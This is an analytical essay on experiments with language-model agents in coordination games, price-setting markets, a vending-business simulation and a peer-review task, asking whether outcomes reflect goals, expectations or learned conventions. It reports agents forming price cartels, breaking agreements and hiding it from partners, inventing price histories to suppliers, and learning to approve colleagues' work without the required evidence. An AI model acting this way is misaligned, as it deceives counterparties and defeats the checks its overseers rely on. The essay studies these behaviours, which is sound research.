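When a team checks although risk dominance predicted it wouldn't, how much a manager should revise their view of the agents' goals, rather than of the theory, depends on how far they trusted the theory. Suppose there is a 10% prior probability that the agents value checking for its own sake, and that agents with this goal both check 90% of the time. Agents without it both check 2% of the time if risk dominance is right and 98% of the time if payoff dominance is right. After seeing one team check, a manager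 certain of risk dominance would put the probability that the agents have the goal at 83%. A manager who gave payoff dominance a 20% chance of being right would put it at only 32%. That manager's probability for payoff dominance would rise from 20% to 69%, so they would learn more about the theory than about the agents.

The experiments on people give little reason for the first manager's certainty. They could test the theories only because the experimenters paid the participants enough to be fairly sure what they wanted. When people did not behave as a theory predicted, it was therefore natural to suspect that the theory was wrong. With AI workers, it is uncertain what the agents want, and awarding them points does not settle the question.

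## Which outcomes language-model agents settle on

Experimenters can give many language models the same instructions and payoffs and compare the outcomes. When two models reach different outcomes, the assigned payoffs can't explain the difference. The models may have different goals, or they may have the same goals but different expectations about how their partners will act.

### Matching without talking

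In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 standard games against copies of themselves, one another and scripted opponents. The models differed little in games that reward coordination, with coordination rates from 0.62 to 0.85. But skill at coordinating doesn't determine which outcome agents coordinate on, since two AI workers that always neglect their checks are as well coordinated as two that always check.

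Language-model agents may settle on the outcome that stands out to them. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions with no right answer, taken from an earlier study of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Depending on the instruction, a model had to simply pick an option, guess what a random partner would choose, or try to match that partner. The researchers measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen respondents give the same answer. If mⱼ of n respondents choose option j, this chance is the sum of mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) over all options, divided by n(n − 1). For ten respondents who split seven to three, it is 48/90, or 0.53.

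When told only to pick, the models agreed with one another more than people did, without trying to match. This gap shrank under the other two instructions, and people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. More reasoning did not help the models. GPT-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in a list the researchers had shuffled. Groups of models from one family agreed much more than mixed groups because their answers varied less.

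Every way of matching gives the same payoff in these games, so the option a group settles on doesn't show which payoffs its members prefer. The agents seem to agree more because they respond similarly to the same text than because they reason about a partner. If this carries over to the checking game, ten teams of copies would probably all settle on the same equilibrium, and a detail as small as the order of the two actions in their instructions might determine which one. A manager would then be right to treat the ten teams as sharing one convention.

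Agents can also build a convention by trial and error. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired language models from a population and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent meetings, yet whole populations settled on one name. Some names could win more often than others even when agents showed no individual preference among them, so testing single agents would not reveal a group's bias toward one equilibrium. A committed minority could also move a population from one name to another.

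### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

The models in Affonso's study differed far more in how often they cooperated. In one of the games, a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People playing a single round cooperate about 37% of the time.

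Differences in expectations alone could explain much of this range. If all players care only about their own points, and all know this, defecting in every round is the only equilibrium when the last round is known. But a player that thinks its partner may return cooperation has reason to cooperate until near the end, and some of the scripted opponents did return it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro behaved like such a player. It cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds, more than 54% of the time in each round through the ninth, and never in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round, as a player with the same goal might if it expected its partner to defect.

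The last round is more revealing, because cooperating there can never raise a player's own score. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of last rounds, whereas the rate for people usually settles between 10% and 20%. Defecting would have earned it 2 more points if its partner cooperated and 1 more if its partner defected, so expectations about the partner can't explain the choice. Affonso suggests that these models may value cooperation for its own sake, and their written reasons mention fairness even in the last round. He allows that they may instead not be inclined to apply last-round reasoning to cooperation.

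A measurement of one model may not hold for its successor, so a manager who had measured how often one model's teams neglect their checks would have to measure again after an upgrade. Among Google's Gemini Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3% in version 2.0 to 56.8% in version 3. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Size accounts for some of the contrast. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, and Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, compared with 69% or more for its larger models.

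### A shared fund with two kinds of equilibrium

Cooperation among copies is hard to interpret when cooperating is an equilibrium. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, therefore used a game in which cooperation is an equilibrium only at some settings. Six players each start with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120 units, they keep what they have left; otherwise, they lose it all with probability p.

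Everyone contributing nothing is always an equilibrium when p is below 1. Suppose instead that each player contributes its fair share of 20 and keeps 20. A player that contributed nothing would sink the fund and keep its 40 units with probability 1 − p, for an average of 40 × (1 − p). Paying the fair share is therefore an equilibrium only if

20 ≥ 40 × (1 − p),

which means that p must be at least one half. At a risk of 0.9, both outcomes are stable. At 0.1, a group that pays its fair share is outside every equilibrium, because any member could raise its average from 20 to 36 by paying nothing. Unequal splits can't rescue the fund at that risk, because nobody would pay more than 4 units and the six together would raise at most 24.

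The researchers tested five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In groups of copies, four of the five contributed roughly the fair share at every risk above zero. These models contributed about as much when the risk was low and contributing made them worse off, so they weren't finding the better equilibrium, even though the high-risk games alone might suggest it. Four of the five contributed even at zero risk, which concern for the other players can't explain, because a contribution there is a pure loss to both the player and the group.

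The prompt may partly explain these results. Its basic version suggested an equal split twice and said the group "must" fill a climate account, but gave the player no goal. Neutral wording made little difference. When the researchers added that only the player's own cash mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying the fair share at high risk. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which option paid more at each risk level, but their contributions still barely changed.

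This looks more like habit than like a goal or a choice between equilibria. It is also hard to call something an agent's own goal when the instructions don't make the payoff its objective, because the agent then has to guess what the organization wants, and contributing at zero risk may be a poor guess. Experimenters who want to compare the agents' behavior with the incentive-only model should first make sure the agents know what to maximize.

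Mixed groups could also fail when five members each paid exactly their fair share and the sixth stopped paying in the last round, although a group that had overpaid could absorb the loss. When p is below 1, the member that contributes least always earns the most in its group, because all members face the same fund and the same risk. Huynh and colleagues simulated agents that copy higher earners. In a population of one six-agent group, copying favored the model that contributed least. In larger populations that mixed at random, when risk was moderate or high, copying favored a model that paid exactly its fair share, because agents in failed groups earned little.

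An organization that keeps the top-scoring agent in each team and replaces the others with copies of it could therefore fill up with free riders without any agent acquiring a new goal.

### One model in several roles

The analysis so far treats two copies of a model as separate players. Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, ask what happens if the player is instead the model's provider, which chooses instructions for many clients to maximize their combined payoff. If each provider guides clients in only one role, the outcomes are the equilibria of the original game. New equilibria can appear only when one provider may guide both sides of the same interaction.

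One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 2 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone cooperator loses 5 and a lone defector loses nothing. One provider guides 90% of the clients in each role and a second guides the rest. The large provider tells its clients to cooperate because they mostly meet one another, and they lose 2.3 on average. The small provider's clients also mostly meet cooperators, so it tells them to defect, and they lose 0.4 on average.

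The same reasoning applies to the checking game at a cost of 0.20, where local work is dominant for separate agents in a single round. If one provider guides 90% of the agents, its clients average 0.385 when they all check and 0.35 when they all work locally, so it would tell them to check. The other provider's clients would then average 0.485 by working locally. The large provider gains from this only if it guides at least about 85% of the agents. If it guided all of them, mutual neglect would also be unstable at a cost of 0.10, because the provider could move both agents to checking at once.

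Whether copies behave this way depends on their training. As Shaki and colleagues acknowledge, developers today typically train models to be useful to the individual user, and such a model would treat each client's game separately. But if a manager saw two copies check in a single round at a cost of 0.20, another explanation might be that the model is pursuing the total payoff of everyone it guides. No individual agent's score rewards that goal, and it isn't quite the same as concern for a colleague. For repeated games, Shaki and colleagues prove a folk theorem for the providers themselves, so several outcomes can again be stable.

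### Sellers that set prices

Most experiments on collusion between AI agents involve markets, where the agents are rivals with different owners. AI workers, by contrast, are colleagues with one employer. Two AI sellers that keep prices high benefit their owners at the customers' expense, so the owners may have little reason to stop them.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) had agents based on DeepSeek-R1, a model with public weights, set prices against each other over many periods. Each agent saw its own price, sales and profit but did not know how demand worked. The researchers made agents patient or myopic by prompting them to maximize profit over a longer or shorter horizon. The table gives average prices relative to the single-round equilibrium price.

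| Sellers | Price above the one-round equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Two myopic agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |

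The first two rows fit the incentive-only model, in which a myopic pair can only compete but a patient pair can either compete or keep prices high. The researchers assigned the patience, so the difference between the rows is not evidence that the agents brought a goal with them. Patient pairs could have kept competing but did not, which does show something about selection. The agents stressed avoiding destructive price wars when they gave their reasons.

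A myopic seller would break any agreement that cost it profit today, but some of the 10% in the mixed pair could arise without the myopic agent taking part in any scheme. In the demand model that the researchers use for their theory, a seller's most profitable price for the current period rises with its rival's price. If the patient agent keeps its price up, the myopic agent therefore earns most by also charging somewhat more than the competitive price.

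The effect of the number of sellers is also ambiguous. Five sellers can sustain high prices if they are patient enough, so the 3% could mean that these agents were not patient enough, or that they were but failed to coordinate on high prices. Keppo and colleagues say that their experiments do not identify how the agents come to collude.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), an earlier study, compared several prompts. According to Keppo and colleagues, the wording could also affect how far prices rose, but prices stayed above the competitive level. If two prompts assign the same objective and produce different prices, the simplest explanation is that the words changed what the agents expected or noticed, as a label does in Schelling's account. But words can also change the objective, in which case the prices are outcomes of different games.

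In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), a message to the sellers clearly did change the objective. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal for 30 rounds in a market where the competitive price was $90. Under the ordinary instructions, the average price was $90.52. The researchers then gave the sellers a message from a chief executive, who announced that they would be scored on the average price of their trades and threatened to decommission any that did not keep healthy margins. The average price rose to $96.26, while average total profit fell from about $451 to $378, though both profit figures are imprecise.

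The incentive-only model predicts higher prices under the new score, because sellers scored on price per trade should be willing to lose some trades. But the message also threatened the sellers' existence, and a seller with its own goal of survival would raise prices too. A monitor alone had brought prices down to $86.24, but they stayed at $96.16 when the researchers added a monitor and also warned that colluding sellers would lose their licenses.

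Under the ordinary instructions, conduct varied by model. Sellers running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 traded at $91.44 on average, and those running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at $88.63. The margins of error overlap, but GPT-4.1 sellers also coordinated more in their reasoning, and Claude sellers were more willing to compromise with buyers. This pattern could come from a preference for fair dealing or from a belief that a high asking price would find no buyer.

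### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and compete for customers. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Each agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, sets its own prices and can see its rivals' prices and stock. The agents can email one another and trade goods or money.

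Li and colleagues, one of whom works at Andon Labs, report that the Arena agents' task is to run their business profitably. They searched the archived prompts they could read and found no instruction for or against collusion or deception. In February 2026, BusinessDay reported a stronger wording for the single-player test, to do whatever it takes to maximize the bank balance. Under either wording, money from a cartel counts toward the score, so forming one doesn't show that an agent has stopped pursuing its assigned payoff, though it may well go against what its developer wanted.

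In the February competition, Claude Opus 4.6 faced Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. According to *Inc.*, Opus 4.6 organized a price cartel among them. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that by late May, the newer Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models did.

In June, models given the same instruction differed in whether they proposed or accepted price fixing. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena runs among Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations that the company ran internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this wide would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

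Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to make proposals. This explains only part of the difference, because the share of its emails about coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a simulated vending competition in July between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which emailed each other under pseudonyms. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch's account, which Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed.

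By a rough calculation, three sellers who charge $2.15 and split the customers equally each earn about 22 cents per customer who comes to the location, while a seller who charges $2.14 earns 64 cents if everyone buys from the cheapest machine. Undercutting therefore raises a seller's profit until the others respond. According to TechFeed, also drawing on TechCrunch, Andon Labs counted eleven broken agreements for Opus 5, two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 broke one agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell Kimi K3 for a week.

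Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion in four Arena games that these newer models played against each other in September. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times. If the two versions had been equally likely to take part, and the games were independent, a split of six out of six against none out of four would occur once in 210 times. The rivals had also changed, but their reluctance can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 5.5 itself rejected collusion.

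These post-by-post accounts each cover a handful of games. Li and colleagues analyzed 2,583 emails from 20 Arena runs with 13 models, using another language model to classify the emails and the simulator's records to check their factual claims. They classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned. About a fifth of those, or fewer than 3% of all emails, involved collusion. False statements were much more common than collusion. An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a rival had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back, or 1.42 times when the researchers compared each agent only with itself. The study is observational, but this pattern suggests that some of the agents' conduct depends on their earlier exchanges. If so, runs with the same models and goals might differ in whether a cartel forms.

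Misalignment rates also varied much more between versions from one developer (a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points) than between developers' averages (about 2 points). Affonso found the reverse for cooperation, where the developer was the best predictor. The two studies measured different things, since most of the misaligned emails were falsehoods and had little to do with cooperation. Both studies show that a new version can behave very differently from the one it replaces.

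### Proposing, joining and refusing

The payoffs give little reason to single out the agent that proposes a cartel as the one with the bad motive. An email costs almost nothing, so an agent that cares only about its bank balance should propose a cartel whenever it sees some chance of acceptance and little to lose. The proposer had to think of the idea and believe that it might work, whereas the recipient already knows that its rival is interested. Making the proposal is therefore evidence of an agent's expectations and initiative, but both agents can have exactly the same goal.

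An agent that proposes high prices may not intend to keep its own prices high. A seller gains when its rivals raise their prices, whether or not it raises its own, which is why Aumann doubted that promises help in games of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, made such a proposal and immediately set a price a cent lower.

Fable 5's written reasoning also suggests that it was pursuing profit. It noted that the payoff from collusion "could be significant" and went ahead. Earlier in one of these runs it had called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", so it knew the rule but put its score first. Andon Labs may be right that the model was rationalizing conduct its training had rewarded. But money was the score, so a model that wanted money or power for itself would have behaved much like one that wanted only to do well on the assigned task. Despite its schemes, Fable 5 finished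 behind both of its rivals.

An observer can learn more from a refusal. An agent that accepts a proposal and then undercuts its rivals will usually earn at least as much as one that refuses, unless the others punish a broken promise more harshly than a refusal. GPT-5.5's refusals in June and Opus 5.5's in September therefore probably reduced their earnings, and a loss of that kind distinguishes pursuing a goal from selecting an equilibrium. The goal here would be benign, like the concern for a partner's safety that Malenfant saw in Fable 5's checks.

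Opus 5.5 refused to fix prices, but it also invented price histories to get discounts from suppliers and refused refunds to customers. That record is better explained by a specific rule against price fixing, learned in training, than by a general commitment to honest business, which it contradicts. Fable 5 would collude and deceive but refused to commit insurance fraud, and Andon Labs speculated that such limits depend more on how easily someone could detect the conduct than on how much harm it would do. If that were true of Opus 5.5, its refusal to fix prices would reflect caution about being caught.

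A disposition to cooperate with whoever is on the other side could also produce cartels. Opus 4.6 had the highest cooperation rate of Affonso's 25 models, it organized the February cartel, and Li and colleagues found that its misaligned emails were mostly explicit proposals to collude. Keeping a price high for a rival has the same payoff structure as cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, so one disposition, which would look like a virtue among colleagues, could lie behind all three behaviors. Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, so this explanation fits it less well, and its cartels look more like the work of an agent whose goal was money.

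## Experiments that change the incentive, the partner or the memory

Claude Opus 5.5 refused the kind of cartel that Opus 5 had joined in Vending-Bench Arena, but it also faced different rivals, so its refusals alone are not enough to tell how much the model had changed. An experimenter can instead change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Explanations that fit the same outcome equally well often lead to different predictions about what will happen after such a change.

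In the software team whose agents have stopped checking each other's work, the manager could replace one agent with a script that always checks, and tell the other agent so. Checking would then earn 0.55 after a deduction of 0.10, while local work would earn 0.50, so an agent that cares only about its assigned payoff should check too. An agent that dislikes the effort by more than 0.05 points should carry on with local work. If agents without this dislike would mistakenly fail to check 5% of the time, and agents with it would fail to check 90% of the time, continued neglect has a likelihood ratio of 18 and raises the probability that the agent has the dislike from 10% to 67%. In the original team, neglect had a likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 4.5, and even that range depended on a guess about equilibrium selection, which the script makes unnecessary.

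The table gives predictions for the changes researchers have tried. In the table, "own goal" means a goal that training has fixed in the model, so the agent brings it to every job.

| Change | Incentives alone | An own goal | A learned convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the partner's action | The agent takes whichever action now pays more | The agent serves the goal even at a loss | The agent carries on at first, then may adjust |
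| Stop all rewards | No prediction, because every action pays the same | The conduct continues | The conduct continues |
| Make the conduct unprofitable | The conduct stops, unless repetition sustains it | The conduct continues, unless the penalty outweighs the goal | The conduct may continue for a while |
| Replace one partner | The agent does what is best against the newcomer | A newcomer running the same model behaves the same way from the start | The remaining agent carries on, and the newcomer has to learn |
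| Wipe the agents' memory | Any equilibrium may follow | The conduct continues or soon returns | The conduct ends, though it may form again |
| Remove the problem that the conduct got around | The agents do what now pays more | The conduct continues, if it was itself the goal | The conduct may end, if the agents see that the reason for it has gone |

Goals and conventions make the same prediction when the rewards stop. They differ most when an experimenter wipes the agents' memory.

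### A partner that follows a script

In Malenfant's scripted games, the partner always checks and passes on an accurate warning, so the tested agent completes its own task safely whatever it does. Its choice affects only its own costs, the team reward and whether its partner runs into the hazard, so one action is best except at an exact tie. Each of five models made 3,015 decisions across 67 combinations of the checking cost (0 to 0.40) and the agent's share of the team reward (none to all).

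GPT-5.6 Sol never checked in the 1,395 decisions where checking would have lowered its payoff, and always checked where it would have raised it. Nemotron-3 Ultra, an Nvidia model with public weights, did almost exactly the same. But when checking did not affect the payoff, Sol checked 68.9% of the time and Nemotron 2.7%. Two models that seem to pursue the same thing can therefore still tend to act differently when their incentives favor neither action.

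Muse Spark 1.1 checked in 70.2% of the decisions where checking lowered its payoff. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also often checked at a loss. Fable 5 checked about 95% of the time even when it had no share in the team reward and each check lowered its payoff by between 0.35 and 0.75 points.

Opus 4.8 had the strangest results, checking in only 14.8% of decisions when checking would lose it 0.05 points, but in about 59% when the loss was larger. An agent that valued its partner's safety at a fixed number of points would do the reverse, checking when the loss was small and stopping when it was large. Opus 4.8 behaved more as if it followed its score until the conflict with its partner's safety became stark enough, and then applied a rule that safety comes first.

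The models also had to give a one-line reason for each choice. At a loss of 0.05, Fable 5 typically worked out that local work had a higher payoff but declined it, writing in one case "I will not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain". However, stated reasoning may not track behavior. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that researchers could steer pricing agents toward collusion or competition without another model detecting the difference in the agents' reasoning.

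Two features of the set-up could make Fable 5's concern look stronger than it is. The prompt asked for a reason that included a check of the payoffs and a "safety-or-format check", which may have led Fable 5 to think about safety. This request cannot explain the differences between the models, because Sol and Nemotron received it too and never checked at a loss. Fable 5 also sometimes described the points as synthetic when the loss was large. An agent that doesn't regard its points as real gives up little by losing them, so its choices in the experiment may be weaker evidence of what it would sacrifice on a job.

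### The same models with free partners

Malenfant also had the models play the whole game with partners that were free to choose. An agent that checked then had to write the warning itself, and its partner had to act on it. The table compares how often the models checked in the two experiments.

| Model | Scripted partner, checking at a loss | Free partner, cost 0.10 | Free partner, cost 0.20 | Free partner, cost 0.40 |
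|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 98.9% | 77.8% | 4.4% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 38.9% | 31.1% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3% | 90.0% | 53.3% | 13.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2% | 47.8% | 53.3% | 3.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.9% | 26.7% | 1.1% | 0% |

Fable 5 checked more often than any other model when its partner was scripted, but less often than any other when its partner was free to choose its own actions. Once a check cost 0.15, it checked 5.6% of the time and did local work nearly all the rest of the time. Sol moved in the opposite direction. It still checked more than three quarters of the time at a cost of 0.20, where local work is dominant for an agent that cares only about its own payoff in a single round. An observer with only the group records would conclude that Sol cares about its colleagues and Fable 5 cares about its score, but the scripted games suggest the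 opposite.

Slightly different payoffs may be part of the explanation. Each agent saw its own payoff in the scripted prompt, along with an instruction to pursue it. With free partners, Malenfant scored each episode by the average of the agents' payoffs. At a cost of 0.20, this average is 0.45 if both agents check, 0.15 if only one does and 0.35 if neither does. Mutual checking is therefore an equilibrium for agents that pursue the average, and it is the better of the two equilibria as long as the cost is below 0.30.

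Sol's behavior fits the average payoff much better than the individual payoffs. It checked 70% of the time when checking cost 0.30, 44.4% at 0.35 and almost never at 0.40. Changing the team reward had a similar effect. At a checking cost of 0.10, agents that pursue their own payoffs can sustain checking only if each agent's half of the reward is at least 0.45, but mutual checking gives a better average once that half is at least 0.30. Sol never checked when the half was worth 0.20, but checked 66.7% of the time at 0.30 and 90% at 0.40.

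The results from larger teams support the same conclusion. In teams of ten, Sol checked 96% of the time. If each of an agent's nine colleagues checks that often, the chance that they all do is about 69%, well below the 90% that would make a check worthwhile for the agent's own payoff. For a check to raise the team's average, that chance needs to be only 6%. So Sol may have had no goal beyond its assigned score in either experiment, provided that it took the average as its score when its partners were free. Opus 4.8 checked 90% of the time in pairs but only 14.7% of the time in teams of ten, as an agent might if it lost confidence that everyone else would check.

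At a cost of 0.15, mutual checking would have raised Fable 5's average score as well as protecting both agents, so the average score does not explain its choices. Formatting errors do not explain them either. Only about half of its agents got through an episode without one, but nearly all of its choices between checking and local work were valid. The errors came later, in the warnings and final decisions. At a cost of 0.10, an agent received a correct warning and then chose well in only 2.2% of cases. Fable 5's teams never succeeded at any of the costs tested.

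Fable 5 could have had the same goal in both experiments. With a scripted partner, it knew that a check would keep the partner safe and that local work would not. With a free partner, a check helps only if the warning gets through and the partner uses it. Suppose Fable 5 values its partner's safety at 0.75 points, about the most it gave up in the scripted games. If a check deducts 0.15 points, checking while its partner works locally leaves Fable 5 0.50 points worse off. It should then do local work if it thinks its warning has less than a two-in-three chance of helping. But the scripted prompt's request for a safety check could also account for the difference in its behavior, and Malenfant's two experiments cannot separate these explanations.

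A group's behavior therefore depends on what its members want, what they expect of one another and which score they think they are pursuing. The scripted games hold the last two fixed, so they are better evidence about the agents' goals but a worse guide to how the same agents will behave in a team.

Malenfant changed the task to distinguish between agents whose results were identical. The automatic method that had rewritten Muse Spark 1.1's prompts also wrote three for Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8's teams reached 100% success with each. One prompt led Opus 4.8 to check every time, while the other two led it to skip nearly every check and, like Muse Spark, rely on the most valuable-looking option being the hazardous one. When Malenfant removed or reversed that pattern, only the first prompt still led to success every time. Another method gives credit for a check only if a replay without it turns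 out worse. With the prompts this method produced, both Opus 4.8 and Muse Spark 1.1 checked every time and succeeded with or without the pattern.

### Approving work without the evidence

A second group of experiments starts from a task that Shi, Zhang and Yang introduced in 2026. In each of a series of episodes, two agents do separate tasks, send each other evidence and then accept or reject each other's work. The rule lets an agent accept only after it has received the complete log of every tool its partner used. The logs run to thousands of characters and the agents can exchange only about a thousand, so the rule always requires them to reject. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across ten models, agents nevertheless began to accept each other's work in 93.6% of runs.

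An agent earns 10 points if its verdict matches the true quality of its partner's work, and another 10 if its partner's verdict matches the true quality of its own. In Luo and colleagues' experiments with the model Qwen3.6-27B, the agents' work was correct about 87% of the time. Without the log, accepting therefore earns an average of 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3. The table uses the 87% figure for both agents. Its last column includes a penalty from a later experiment, which deducts 10 points from an agent each time it accepts without the log.

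| Agent's verdict | Partner's verdict | Agent's average payoff | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 17.4 | 7.4 |
| Accept | Reject | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Reject | Accept | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Reject | Reject | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Without the penalty, accepting is worth 7.4 points more than rejecting, whatever the partner does. This game therefore has only one equilibrium in a single episode, unlike the checking game at a cost of 0.10. If the agents pursue points alone, they should accept. They begin by rejecting, probably because their instructions tell them to maximize reward while complying with the rule.

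The agents learn from the feedback to accept without the log. An agent that follows the rule is repeatedly told that its verdict was wrong, and it writes a private reflection after each episode. Luo and colleagues examined 100 agents running Qwen3.6 and found that 98 wrote a reflection loosening the rule before they first accepted without the log. After such a reflection, an agent that had been rejecting accepted in the next episode 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after other reflections.

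### Stopping the reward or adding a penalty

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, October 2026) examined what happens to this conduct after it has formed. The experiments used three models: OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Once a pair had accepted each other's work twice, Cahyono saved its history and resumed from it several times, making a different change each time. There were 15 histories per model.

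When the rewards stopped without notice, pairs still accepted each other's work in 78% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna and in 100% with each of the other two models. When a notice told the agents that nobody would pay rewards any longer, the rates were 56% with GPT-6-Luna and 100% and 97% with the other two. The notice had more effect in a small trial with a different kind of task, searching a database, where GPT-6-Luna pairs accepted in 12 of 25 episodes without the notice but in only 1 of 25 with it.

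This persistence does not prove that the agents had come to want something other than points, because with no reward every verdict earns the same number of points. Accepting and rejecting are both best responses, so the incentive-only model is compatible with anything the agents do. The comparison with other pairs is more informative. For each model, Cahyono ran 15 pairs that had never received a reward, and none of them ever accepted each other's work. These pairs had the same payoffs and ran the same models as the pairs whose reward had stopped, so the difference must come from the pairs' histories.

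A penalty is a better test because it can make accepting worse than rejecting. If a partner's work is correct with probability *p*, an agent that accepts without the log earns 10*p* − 10 from its verdict under the penalty, and one that rejects earns 10 − 10*p*. Rejecting is better unless the partner is always right, and again the partner's verdict makes no difference. But when the agents received the penalty without explanation, they accepted each other's work in 66%, 100% and 98% of episodes, compared with 83%, 100% and 100% with the reward and no penalty.

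The penalty was weaker than it sounds, so this result may not contradict the incentive-only model, though it appears to. When the partner's work is correct, accepting and rejecting both score zero, because the 10-point penalty cancels the 10 points for accepting. The scores differ only when the work is faulty. With partners that are right 87% of the time, an agent had about a 43% chance of meeting any faulty work in the four episodes that Cahyono ran, so many agents could have finished the test without any sign that rejecting now earned more.

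The penalty also turned the task into a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does best to reject, but both earn more if both accept (7.4 each) than if both reject (2.6 each). This holds whenever their work is correct more than 75% of the time. Agents that expect to keep working together could therefore sustain mutual acceptance by threatening to reject, provided their discount factor is at least about 0.35. An agent relying on such a threat should stop accepting when its partner starts to reject. Cahyono did not test this under the penalty, but when an agent's partner was replaced after the reward had stopped, the agent mostly kept accepting.

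Adding a message to the penalty made more difference than the penalty itself. When the message told the agents that they had broken the rule, acceptance fell to 19% with GPT-6-Luna, 82% with DeepSeek and 86% with Gemini. The points were the same as before, so GPT-6-Luna must have responded to the message. It may have worked out what the penalty meant for its score, or it may have cared about the rule once reminded of it.

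### Replacing a partner or wiping the memory

Cahyono replaced a partner by wiping one agent's memory and leaving the other's intact. With the reward stopped, the agent that kept its memory went on accepting its partner's unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. The agents whose memory was wiped never accepted unverified work. This is hard to reconcile with a goal of approving colleagues' work that training had fixed in the model, because both agents ran the same model and should both have had that goal.

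The remaining agents kept accepting work from partners that rejected theirs every time, so they were not simply returning a favor. They seem to have learned that a summary was good enough evidence and to have treated accepting it as normal. The partner still had some influence. With their old partners, GPT-6-Luna agents had accepted in 88% of verdicts and Gemini agents in 100%.

When Cahyono replaced one agent and kept the reward, mutual acceptance formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 when both were replaced. DeepSeek pairs always formed it again in either case. Mutual acceptance also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer ran a different model. The newcomer could learn to accept from the reward, with little teaching from the remaining agent, so only one agent had to learn instead of two. Gemini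 newcomers were the only ones that clearly accepted more often beside a remaining agent than beside another new agent.

Wiping both agents' memories after the reward had stopped ended mutual acceptance in all 45 histories. This is the strongest evidence in the study for a learned convention over a fixed goal. The wipe removes an agent's record of earlier episodes but leaves the trained model unchanged. If training had given the model a goal of approving its colleague's work, that goal would have survived the wipe, and the agents should have kept accepting or soon resumed. Instead they rejected each other's work, like agents that had never received a reward.

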